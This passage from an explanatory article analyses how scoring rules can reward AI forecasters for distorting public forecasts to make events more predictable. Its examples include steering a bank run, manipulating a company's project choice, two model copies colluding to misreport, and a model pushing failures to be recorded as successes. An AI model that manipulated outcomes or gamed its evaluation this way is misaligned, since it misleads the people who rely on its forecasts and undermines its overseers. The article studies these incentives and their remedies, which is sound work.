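If she raises her report from 0.80 by d, the real chance of success rises by only 0.2d. Her report is then off by 0.8d, and this inaccuracy adds 0.64d² to her loss. But the higher chance of success also makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers her loss by 0.12d + 0.04d². For small d, the reduction is far larger than the increase, so she does better by exaggerating. The net reduction is largest at d = 0.1 and shrinks to zero at d = 0.2, where she reports 100%.

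Other cases where f is a straight line work the same way. Let α be the change in the event's probability for each unit of change in the report. If α is below 1/2, the best report under the Brier score is further from 1/2 than the fixed point is, by a factor of

(1 − α)/(1 − 2α),

up to the limits of 0 and 1. For the analyst the factor is 4/3, which turns a distance of 0.3 into 0.4. If the fixed point were 0.875 or higher, she would report 1. When α is 1/2 or more, the best report is 1 for any fixed point above 1/2 and 0 for any fixed point below it.

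### No strictly proper rule avoids the problem

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a case where that probability is the only fixed point, yet another report scores better. Their proof starts from an extreme case in which the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces, so every report is honest. Some reports still score better than others, because the bowl G, which gives the expected score of an honest report, has no flat stretches.

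Now suppose the real probability is slightly closer to 0.8 than the report p is, so that f(p) = 0.9p + 0.08. The report matches the real probability only at the fixed point, 0.8, where the expected Brier loss is 0.16. A report of 1 makes the real probability 0.98 and has an expected loss of 0.02. Under any other strictly proper rule, some dishonest report still has a better expected score than the fixed point if the pull towards the fixed point is weak enough.

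One might hope that such cases are rare, but they are typical. Recall that a forecaster who reports p selects the line tangent to the bowl at p. Her expected score is the height of that line at the event's real probability:

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

Here f′(p) is the forecaster's influence at p, G′(p) is the slope of the bowl and G″(p) is its curvature. The left side is the error in her report. It is zero only if her influence is zero at p or the bowl is level there. Under the Brier score, the bowl is level only at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the probability of either coincidence is zero. A best report of exactly 0 or 1 can still be a fixed point.

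### How large the error can be

The same equation limits the error. If L is the forecaster's greatest possible influence at any report, then

error ≤ L × (size of the bowl's slope ÷ its curvature).

The slope determines how much the forecaster gains by shifting the event's probability, and the curvature determines how much she loses by misreporting. For the Brier score, the ratio of slope to curvature is at most 1/2, so an influence of 0.2 can produce an error of at most 10 percentage points. For the logarithmic score, the ratio is at most about 0.22, so the same influence can produce an error of at most about 4.5 points. Under the logarithmic score, the analyst would report about 85.5% when the real chance would be 81.1%.

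If L is below 1, the best report also can't be further from the fixed point than this bound divided by 1 − L. But a report can be far from the fixed point and still be nearly accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the event's chance rises by 0.97 percentage points for each point the report rises, until the chance reaches 80% and stays there. The only fixed point is 80%. Under the Brier score, the best report is 0%, which lowers the chance to 2.4%. That report is off by only 2.4 points, but an honest report of 80% would have made the event likely.

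In simulations with two outcomes and a straight-line f, the limits can be reached under both the Brier and the logarithmic score when the influence is at most 0.5. At an influence of 0.5, the worst error under the Brier score is 25 percentage points. With more influence the errors shrink, because the reported probability can't exceed 1 and the true probability follows it closely.

They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random rules for how the real probabilities respond to the report. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average error under the Brier score was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. Error here is the straight-line distance between the reported and real probabilities, so overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 counts as about 0.1. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this setting.

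However, these random rules gave the forecaster a lot of power. The reported trend implies an average influence of about 0.56, meaning that some change in the forecast would move the real probabilities by more than half as much. Few published forecasts have nearly that much effect. With two outcomes and an influence of 0.01, the error under the Brier score is at most half a percentage point.

### Choosing between fixed points

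Some events have several fixed points, and the forecaster can then choose between different futures even if she reports honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use its forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% but only 0.09 at 10% and at 90%. A forecaster who wanted a good score would never choose 60%, and the convexity of G rules out a middle fixed point under every strictly proper score.

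Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, but neither is the best report. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected loss is 0.054. The best low forecast, about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078. An AI that maximized its expected score would therefore announce that a run is certain, even though the bank would probably have survived if the AI had given an honest forecast of 10%.

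### Tuning the rule

Since the error depends on the ratio of slope to curvature, a designer can try to make this ratio small everywhere. For an event with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues do this with the exponential bowl

G(p) = e^(Kp)/K,

whose slope divided by its curvature is always 1/K. With K = 20, the analyst would report 81.25%, and the real chance would be 80.25%. A larger K would bring the two closer still.

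The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 20, a small misreport near 75% lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much as one of the same size near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. A model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that under every rule with this kind of guarantee, the stakes grow exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

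The exponential score also rewards the event itself, because G increases over the whole range from 0 to 1. In the bank example, it strongly favours the 90% fixed point over the 10% one. A designer could use the mirror image of the score to favour a safe bank, but would first have to decide which outcome is better. Even if the tuned rule makes the forecaster's reports almost honest, it gives her a strong preference about which outcome occurs.

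Tuning can't make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose candidates A, B and C have chances of 60%, 20% and 20% if the forecaster reports those numbers. If she instead puts B ahead of C, some of C's supporters switch to A, and C loses a fifth of a percentage point to A for every point she moves from C to B. If she reports 60%, 25% and 15%, the real chances become 61%, 20% and 19%. Her expected Brier loss, summed over the three candidates, falls from 0.560 to 0.556 because misreporting the chances of B and C makes A more likely to win.

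With three outcomes, G is a surface over a triangle of possible reports, with contour lines like those on a map. The forecaster can shift her report along a contour line, where G is constant, if doing so moves the real probabilities toward higher G. For small shifts, her gain is proportional to the steepness of the surface times the size of the shift. Her loss is proportional to the steepness, times how sharply the contour bends, times the square of the size of the shift. Making the surface steeper multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't discourage her. Sharper bends would discourage her, but a contour around the middle of the triangle must be fairly wide, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that it always has a stretch that bends only gently.

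Their theorem shows that when the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least about 0.013 times that influence. This bound is tiny, so the best possible rule for three outcomes might still be fairly good. The theorem does not show that errors as large as those in the five-outcome simulations are unavoidable.

### Adding audits

A different approach is to check whether the forecaster misreported. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) imagines a financial institution that publishes a false economic figure and later has to hand over its documents. Chan studies two ways a forecast can affect an event. Under "drift", the event's chance moves part of the way from its original value towards the report, as in the analyst's case, where the original chance is 80%. Under "reversion", an extreme report moves the chance back towards 50%, as when voters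 stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win.

Reversion can reverse the direction in which the forecaster misreports. Suppose a candidate's original chance of winning is 80%. In Chan's formula for reversion, the fixed point, where the report equals the resulting chance, is about 73%. The best report under the Brier score is lower, at about 68%, which leaves the real chance at 76%. The forecaster understates the chance so that the candidate's supporters will vote and the result will be easier to predict.

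Chan counts a report as honest if it equals the event's original chance. Under drift, that chance is also the fixed point, but under reversion it isn't. If the forecaster reports the original 80%, the candidate's real chance falls to about 69%, so readers who trusted the report would be misled. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as manipulation when every report changes the event.

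In Chan's model, a forecaster is more likely to fail an audit the further her report is from the original chance. Suppose the expected penalty for the analyst is k(p − 0.8)². Her best report then exceeds 0.80 by

0.06/(0.6 + k).

Without audits (k = 0), she exaggerates by 10 percentage points. With k = 5.4, she exaggerates by one point, and no finite penalty reduces this to zero. Chan proves that no finite penalty eliminates misreporting under any strictly proper score, with either drift or reversion, unless the original chance is 0, 1/2 or 1. The expected penalty depends on the square of the misreport, so for a small enough misreport it is smaller than the gain.

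Chan solves this by removing the score and paying the forecaster the same amount whatever she reports and whatever happens, minus the penalty if she fails an audit. Her report then affects her pay only through the expected penalty, which is lowest when she reports the original chance. A constant payment isn't strictly proper, so the audit has to provide the whole incentive for honesty.

This works only if the auditor can recognize a misreport, and Chan points out that a false forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. Chan also doubts that the idea extends easily to algorithms, because it is unclear how to impose the penalty. A developer could subtract it from a model's training reward, but would still need to find out what the model should have reported.

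### Scoring only the inaccuracy

Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the misreport from outcomes. The forecaster's expected Brier loss is the sum of the event's unpredictability and her inaccuracy, and she exaggerates because doing so can make the event more predictable. They therefore penalize only the inaccuracy, (p − f(p))², where p is her forecast and f(p) is the event's probability given that forecast.

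The person who scores the forecast doesn't know f(p), but can estimate the inaccuracy if the same report applies to several independent events with the same probability. If a share r of n such events happen, the penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average, the subtraction removes the part of the gap between r and p that comes from chance. The expected penalty is then exactly (p − f(p))², even with only two events. The analyst's expected penalty would be zero for a report of 0.80 and 0.0064 for a report of 0.90, so the analyst would do best to report honestly.

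This method doesn't help with events that happen only once, such as the failure of a particular bank. It also leaves a forecaster indifferent between fixed points. If many identical banks each had a 10% chance of a run after a forecast of 10%, and a 90% chance after a forecast of 90%, either forecast would have an expected penalty of zero.

### Which forecasters would misreport

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster maximizes its expected score and knows how the event's probability depends on its report. The analyst would report 0.90 only if both were true of her. If she wanted a high score but believed the chance was 80% whatever she said, she would report 0.80. She would also report 0.80 if she knew her influence but only wanted her number to be correct once she had announced it.

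A forecaster who knows she has influence but misjudges its size may gain nothing by exploiting it. Suppose the analyst correctly puts the fixed point at 0.80 but thinks her influence is 0.4 when it is 0.2. She would report 1, and her actual expected loss would be 0.160, no better than if she had reported honestly.

Their theorems don't show that a model trained on proper scores meets these assumptions. Oesterheld and colleagues themselves suggest that an AI trained on historical data might try to match its report to its picture of the world without considering the report's effects. If that picture correctly included people's reactions, the AI's report would match its beliefs only at a fixed point. Turtel and colleagues trained models to forecast events that were already over, so exaggerated forecasts couldn't have made those events more predictable. Training methods that use live outcomes,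 markets, or conditional and joint forecasts change the incentives in other ways.

An exaggerated public forecast would also be weak evidence that a model was trying to influence events. A model that forecasts 90% when the chance is 82% may just be overconfident, as models trained with standard GRPO often were. To help distinguish the two, developers could ask the model for one forecast that it expects them to publish and another that it expects them to keep private. If the company's chance without a published forecast is 80%, a model that maximized its expected score and could predict its influence would report 90% in public and 80% in private, while an overconfident model would probably exaggerate in both.

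## Can training remove the reward for influencing outcomes?

The easiest way to avoid rewarding a forecaster for its influence is to train it only on events that are already over, as Turtel and colleagues did. The scoring formula stays the same, but the forecasts can't affect the outcomes they are scored against.

### What past events leave open

Suppose one model reports the number that will match the event's probability once the number is public, and another reports the number with the best expected score. On past events, both models give the same reports, so training rewards them equally. If they replaced the analyst in the previous section, whose forecasts sway investors, the first would report 80% and the second 90%.

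*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways a forecaster could come to influence outcomes even if no one trained it to. In one of them, the model learns from historical data, then generalizes to a setting where its forecasts have effects. Hudson doesn't estimate how likely this is, and we can't find out by training on past events, because the model has no chance to influence them.

A model that isn't trying to improve its score can also make inaccurate forecasts, because its training data come from a world without those forecasts. Hudson imagines an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A model trained on records from before the unit used forecasts would report 90%, the patient would get extra care, and the real chance would be 20%. No forecast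 can be accurate, since anything above 70% makes the chance 20% and anything else makes it 90%. Reporting exactly 70% gives the best Brier score, but leaves the patient without the extra care.

The forecast of 90% is still useful, because it is correct about what would happen if the doctors never saw it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on this problem tried to have AI systems predict counterfactual worlds that their forecasts can't influence. After deployment, a developer could still collect outcomes that the forecasts didn't influence by withholding some forecasts at random and scoring only those. In the hospital, however, that would mean leaving some patients without care that would probably save them.

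### Retraining with the outcomes held fixed

Developers usually retrain a model as new data come in, and some of those data will concern events that the model's earlier forecasts influenced. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simple version of this process. In each round, the developer collects the outcomes that followed the current report, p, and finds the report that would have scored best against them. This becomes the next report. With a strictly proper score and enough outcomes, it equals f(p), the event's real probability when the model reports p.

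For the analyst, f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. If she starts at 0.50, her next reports are 0.74, 0.788 and 0.798, approaching the fixed point at 0.80. She would also move away from a report of 0.90, even though it has the best expected score. Success follows that report in 82% of cases, and on those outcomes 0.82 scores better than 0.90. The procedure never compares these outcomes with the ones a different report would have produced, so it doesn't reward making events more predictable.

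The newspaper AI that forecasts a bank run is a more troubling case, because forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. If readers react as in the previous section, repeated retraining changes the forecast as follows:

| First forecast | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 31.7% | 11.6% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
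| 70% | 71.8% | 80.3% | 88.0% | 90% |

A forecast of 60% is accurate but unstable. The slope of f there is 1.225, so a small gap between the forecast and 60% grows by about 22.5% each round. At 10% and 90% the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so small gaps shrink. Any first forecast below 60% therefore drifts to 10%, and any above it drifts to 90%. An AI that started at 61% would end up forecasting a 90% chance of a run and helping to cause one. A table of adjustable numbers would do the same, so a self-fulfilling forecast doesn't require a wish to influence the bank.

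Retraining moves away from 60%, the fixed point with the worst expected score, but whether it favours predictable outcomes in general depends on how readers react. Suppose they distrust extreme forecasts, so that f(p) = p + p(p − 0.5)(p − 1). Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are then all accurate, and those of 0% and 100% have no expected loss. Yet if the first forecast is 90%, retraining moves it to 86%, then to 82%, and eventually to 50%, where the outcome is as unpredictable as possible.

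Retraining may also never settle on one forecast. It converges from any starting point if a change in the report always moves the real probability by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the report. The intensive-care example doesn't meet this condition. If each round fully replaces the old forecast, the reports alternate between 90% and 20%. Hudson notes that if training moves in small steps, the forecast fluctuates around the 70% threshold.

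Holding the outcomes fixed changes how the algorithm assigns reward, but it does not test whether a model is disposed to favor a particular outcome. The average training update for the bank forecaster is zero at both 10% and 90%. A model disposed to make the bank fail could therefore settle on 90%, and retraining would not correct it because the forecast would be accurate.

### Regret and prediction markets

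Another way to hold the outcomes fixed is to judge a forecaster by its regret, meaning how much better a competitor would have scored on the same outcomes. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the competitor knows the forecast and the probability that results from it, but not the outcome. If the analyst reports 0.90, the best competitor reports the resulting probability, 0.82, so her expected regret is (0.90 − 0.82)² = 0.0064. If she reports 0.80, her expected regret is zero. They prove that, under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret approaches zero if and only if the average gap between its reports and the real probabilities does.

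If the competitor could see the outcomes in advance, it would always have a perfect score. Minimizing regret would then be the same as maximizing one's own score, and the analyst would go back to reporting 0.90. The same happens if the developers judge the competitor by the outcomes that its own reports would have caused.

In a prediction market, many forecasters share the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a simplified market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts and scores each trader on her own. If ten traders with equal weight replaced the analyst, each would have a tenth of her influence. When none of them could gain by changing her own forecast, all ten would report about 80.8%, and the real chance would be about 80.2%. This approach changes how readers use each forecast but keeps the same scoring rule. A trader with a large weight can still distort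 the published average. Ten copies of one model might also act together, which would give them the analyst's full influence and the same reason to report 90%.

### When the algorithm brings the reward back

Two algorithms that use the same scoring rule can differ in whether they reward influence. When a model outputs a probability directly, the algorithm treats the recorded outcome as fixed, so the average push under the logarithmic score is f(p) − p, which is zero at the analyst's fixed point of 0.80. When a model writes its forecast as text, reinforcement learning strengthens whole answers that scored well, including any that scored well because they changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, can therefore lead back to the forecast with the best expected score.

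Whether this happens with GRPO depends on how the developers collect the outcomes. Suppose a model in the analyst's position writes two answers, 0.80 and 0.90. These are the expected Brier losses:

| Published answer | Chance of success | Loss for 0.80 | Loss for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| 0.90 | 82% | 0.148 | 0.154 |

If the developers publish one answer and score both against the outcome that follows, 0.80 does better whichever one they publish. If they instead publish 0.80 for one company and 0.90 for a similar one, and score each answer against its own company's outcome, 0.90 does better, with an expected penalty of 0.154 compared with 0.160 for 0.80. These figures come from the formulas, not from an experiment on a language model.

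Developers can also reward influence by choosing between finished models. Suppose one version of a model reports 0.80 and another reports 0.90 because it is slightly overconfident. If the developers run both on live events and keep the one with the better average score, they keep the overconfident one, even if neither version's training rewarded influence.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection on very simple learners. In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for each. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would not vary at all in the next round. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly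 replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy in the current round to make the next round easier to predict.

In the other test, a learner chose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its current reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. The researchers set the algorithms to count only the current reward, so the learners should always have defected. They did with a simple policy gradient, but with population-based training they often cooperated. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without any selection between learners. When a learner that usually cooperates does so again, its reward tends to include the extra point from cooperating in the previous round. The algorithm credits that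 point to the current action instead of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from what it did. This mostly worked in both tests but failed in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training had made predictions accurate sooner but also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. These results led them to call offline training a common but "potentially brittle" safeguard, because a developer who doesn't know why a model ignores its influence could undo the protection with a harmless-looking change. Their learners were far simpler than a language model, and the researchers deliberately built the opportunities for influence into the tests.

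### Forecasts that depend on the reader's response

Developers can change the question instead of the training. In the Covid-19 example from the previous section, every forecast was wrong because the government's response to it reversed the outcome. Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for two forecasts, one assuming the government imposes social distancing and one assuming it doesn't. The correct probability of many cases is then 0 with distancing and 1 without it, and both forecasts stay correct whatever the government does after reading them.

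This works if the forecast affects the event only through the response specified in the question. A forecast of a bank run "if the central bank guarantees deposits" doesn't qualify if depositors also read it and decide whether to withdraw. The question also has to describe the response in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant. A forecaster that predicts she won't enjoy her meal could still lead her to order something cheap.

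Where the condition holds, one round of retraining is enough in principle to make the forecasts correct for every response that occurs, and they stay correct afterwards. But a model can draw the wrong conclusion from past records if something else affects both the response and the outcome. If doctors gave extra care mainly to the sickest patients, a model might learn that patients who receive it often die, even though the care helps them. Boeken and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

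Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to influence outcomes. Suppose a company must choose between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance. It asks for a forecast of each and picks the project with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports honestly, the company picks A and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company picks B and her expected loss is about 0.19. Her forecast for B is accurate, and her false forecast for A is never tested because the company doesn't pursue A.

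Othman and Sandholm, who devised the original version of this example, proved in 2010 that the problem is general. If a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the outcomes symmetrically can guarantee that the decision maker takes the best action. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result that if the reader's response can depend on the forecast in any way at all, ordinary proper scores can reward a false forecast even for the response that occurs.

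One solution is to test the less promising option occasionally. Suppose the company picks the project with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice it made. Her expected total is

0.99 × (score for the likely choice ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × (score for the unlikely choice ÷ 0.01).

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of her two expected scores, so she gains nothing by influencing the company's choice. Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 2011, and it changes both the reward and how the company uses the forecast. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and that training with tiny probabilities needs a huge amount of data.

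The company could instead reward the forecaster when the project succeeds. Suppose she gets one point if the chosen project succeeds, plus 0.2 times (1 − her Brier loss). Honest forecasts earn her 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 points in expectation, and steering the company to B earns her only about 0.41. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works as long as the difference in expected value between the actions is larger than the weight on the accuracy score, here 0.2. But the reward is no longer for accuracy alone, so a forecaster that came to want it would want projects to succeed, and might try to make them succeed or to have failures recorded as successes. The company must also be able to state what it values, which is easy for a yes-or-no project and much harder for a public policy.

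None of these methods will help if the forecaster is bad at conditional questions, as language models were in the Forecasting Research Institute's test. That test is at least a year old, so newer models may do better. Past events are also less useful for training on such questions, because records contain an outcome only for the response that occurred. A hospital's records show whether a patient survived with extra care, but not whether the same patient would have survived without it.

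### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and give each one her own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, reports pᵢ and pⱼ, and a real probability q for the chosen action, the expected result for forecaster i under the Brier score is

(pⱼ − q)² − (pᵢ − q)².

The event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), cancels out. If one forecaster steers the company to a more predictable project, the other benefits just as much, so neither gains an advantage. Context swapping similarly passed the benefit of one learner's actions to another. If GRPO scores all the answers in a group against one outcome and doesn't divide by the spread, it makes the same comparison, apart from a constant factor. This is why 0.80 did better in both rows of the earlier table.

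The company also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it takes the most favourable forecast it receives for each project and picks the project whose forecast is best. Suppose both forecasters report 20% for A and 25% for B. The company picks B, and both score zero. If one of them switches to an honest 50% for A, the company picks A, and that forecaster gains 0.09 while the other loses the same amount. A forecaster who overstates B at 60% gets B chosen but loses about 0.12 to a rival who honestly reports 25%.

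Hudson proves that if no forecaster can gain by changing only her own reports, the company picks the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes symmetrically, only this type can guarantee that result. The incentive to be honest about rejected actions is weaker, but it rules out extreme lies. For example, suppose B's real chance is 40% and one forecaster reports 0%. Her rival could report 51% for B, get it chosen over A, and gain about 0.15.

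The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a forecaster may want to steer the company towards the project her rival understands least. Suppose both know that A has a 50% chance, but the rival wrongly believes that B has a 45% chance when it has 25%. The better-informed forecaster reports 0% for A and 25% for B. If the company averages their forecasts, it gets 25% for A and 35% for B, so it picks the worse project and she gains 0.04. Hudson proves that averaging is also safe for two fully informed forecasters if the company maximizes expected value, but leaves unequal information for future work.

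Hudson tested joint scoring with small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker chose an action based on the forecasts, and the training deliberately rewarded the effect of the forecasts on that choice. Without joint scoring, the models became most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker stopped getting better results. With joint scoring, both the accuracy and the decisions kept improving.

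In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training one group as if on historical data, with no reward for influencing the choice, made it less manipulative. Joint scoring against an identical copy had about the same effect, as expected, since it produces nearly identical parameter updates. Joint scoring between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced manipulation faster and further. The result for historical data suggests that training on past events can reduce manipulation a model has already learned as well as avoid rewarding it, at least in small networks.

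Even with joint scoring, a forecaster with a goal other than its score could still misreport. The rival is supposed to lower a misreporter's score, but the proof assumes that the rival's reports stay the same when the forecaster changes its own. Two copies of one model may reason alike and misreport alike. If both were trying to get the company to choose project B, each could report 20% for A and 25% for B, and each would score zero, as if both had been honest.
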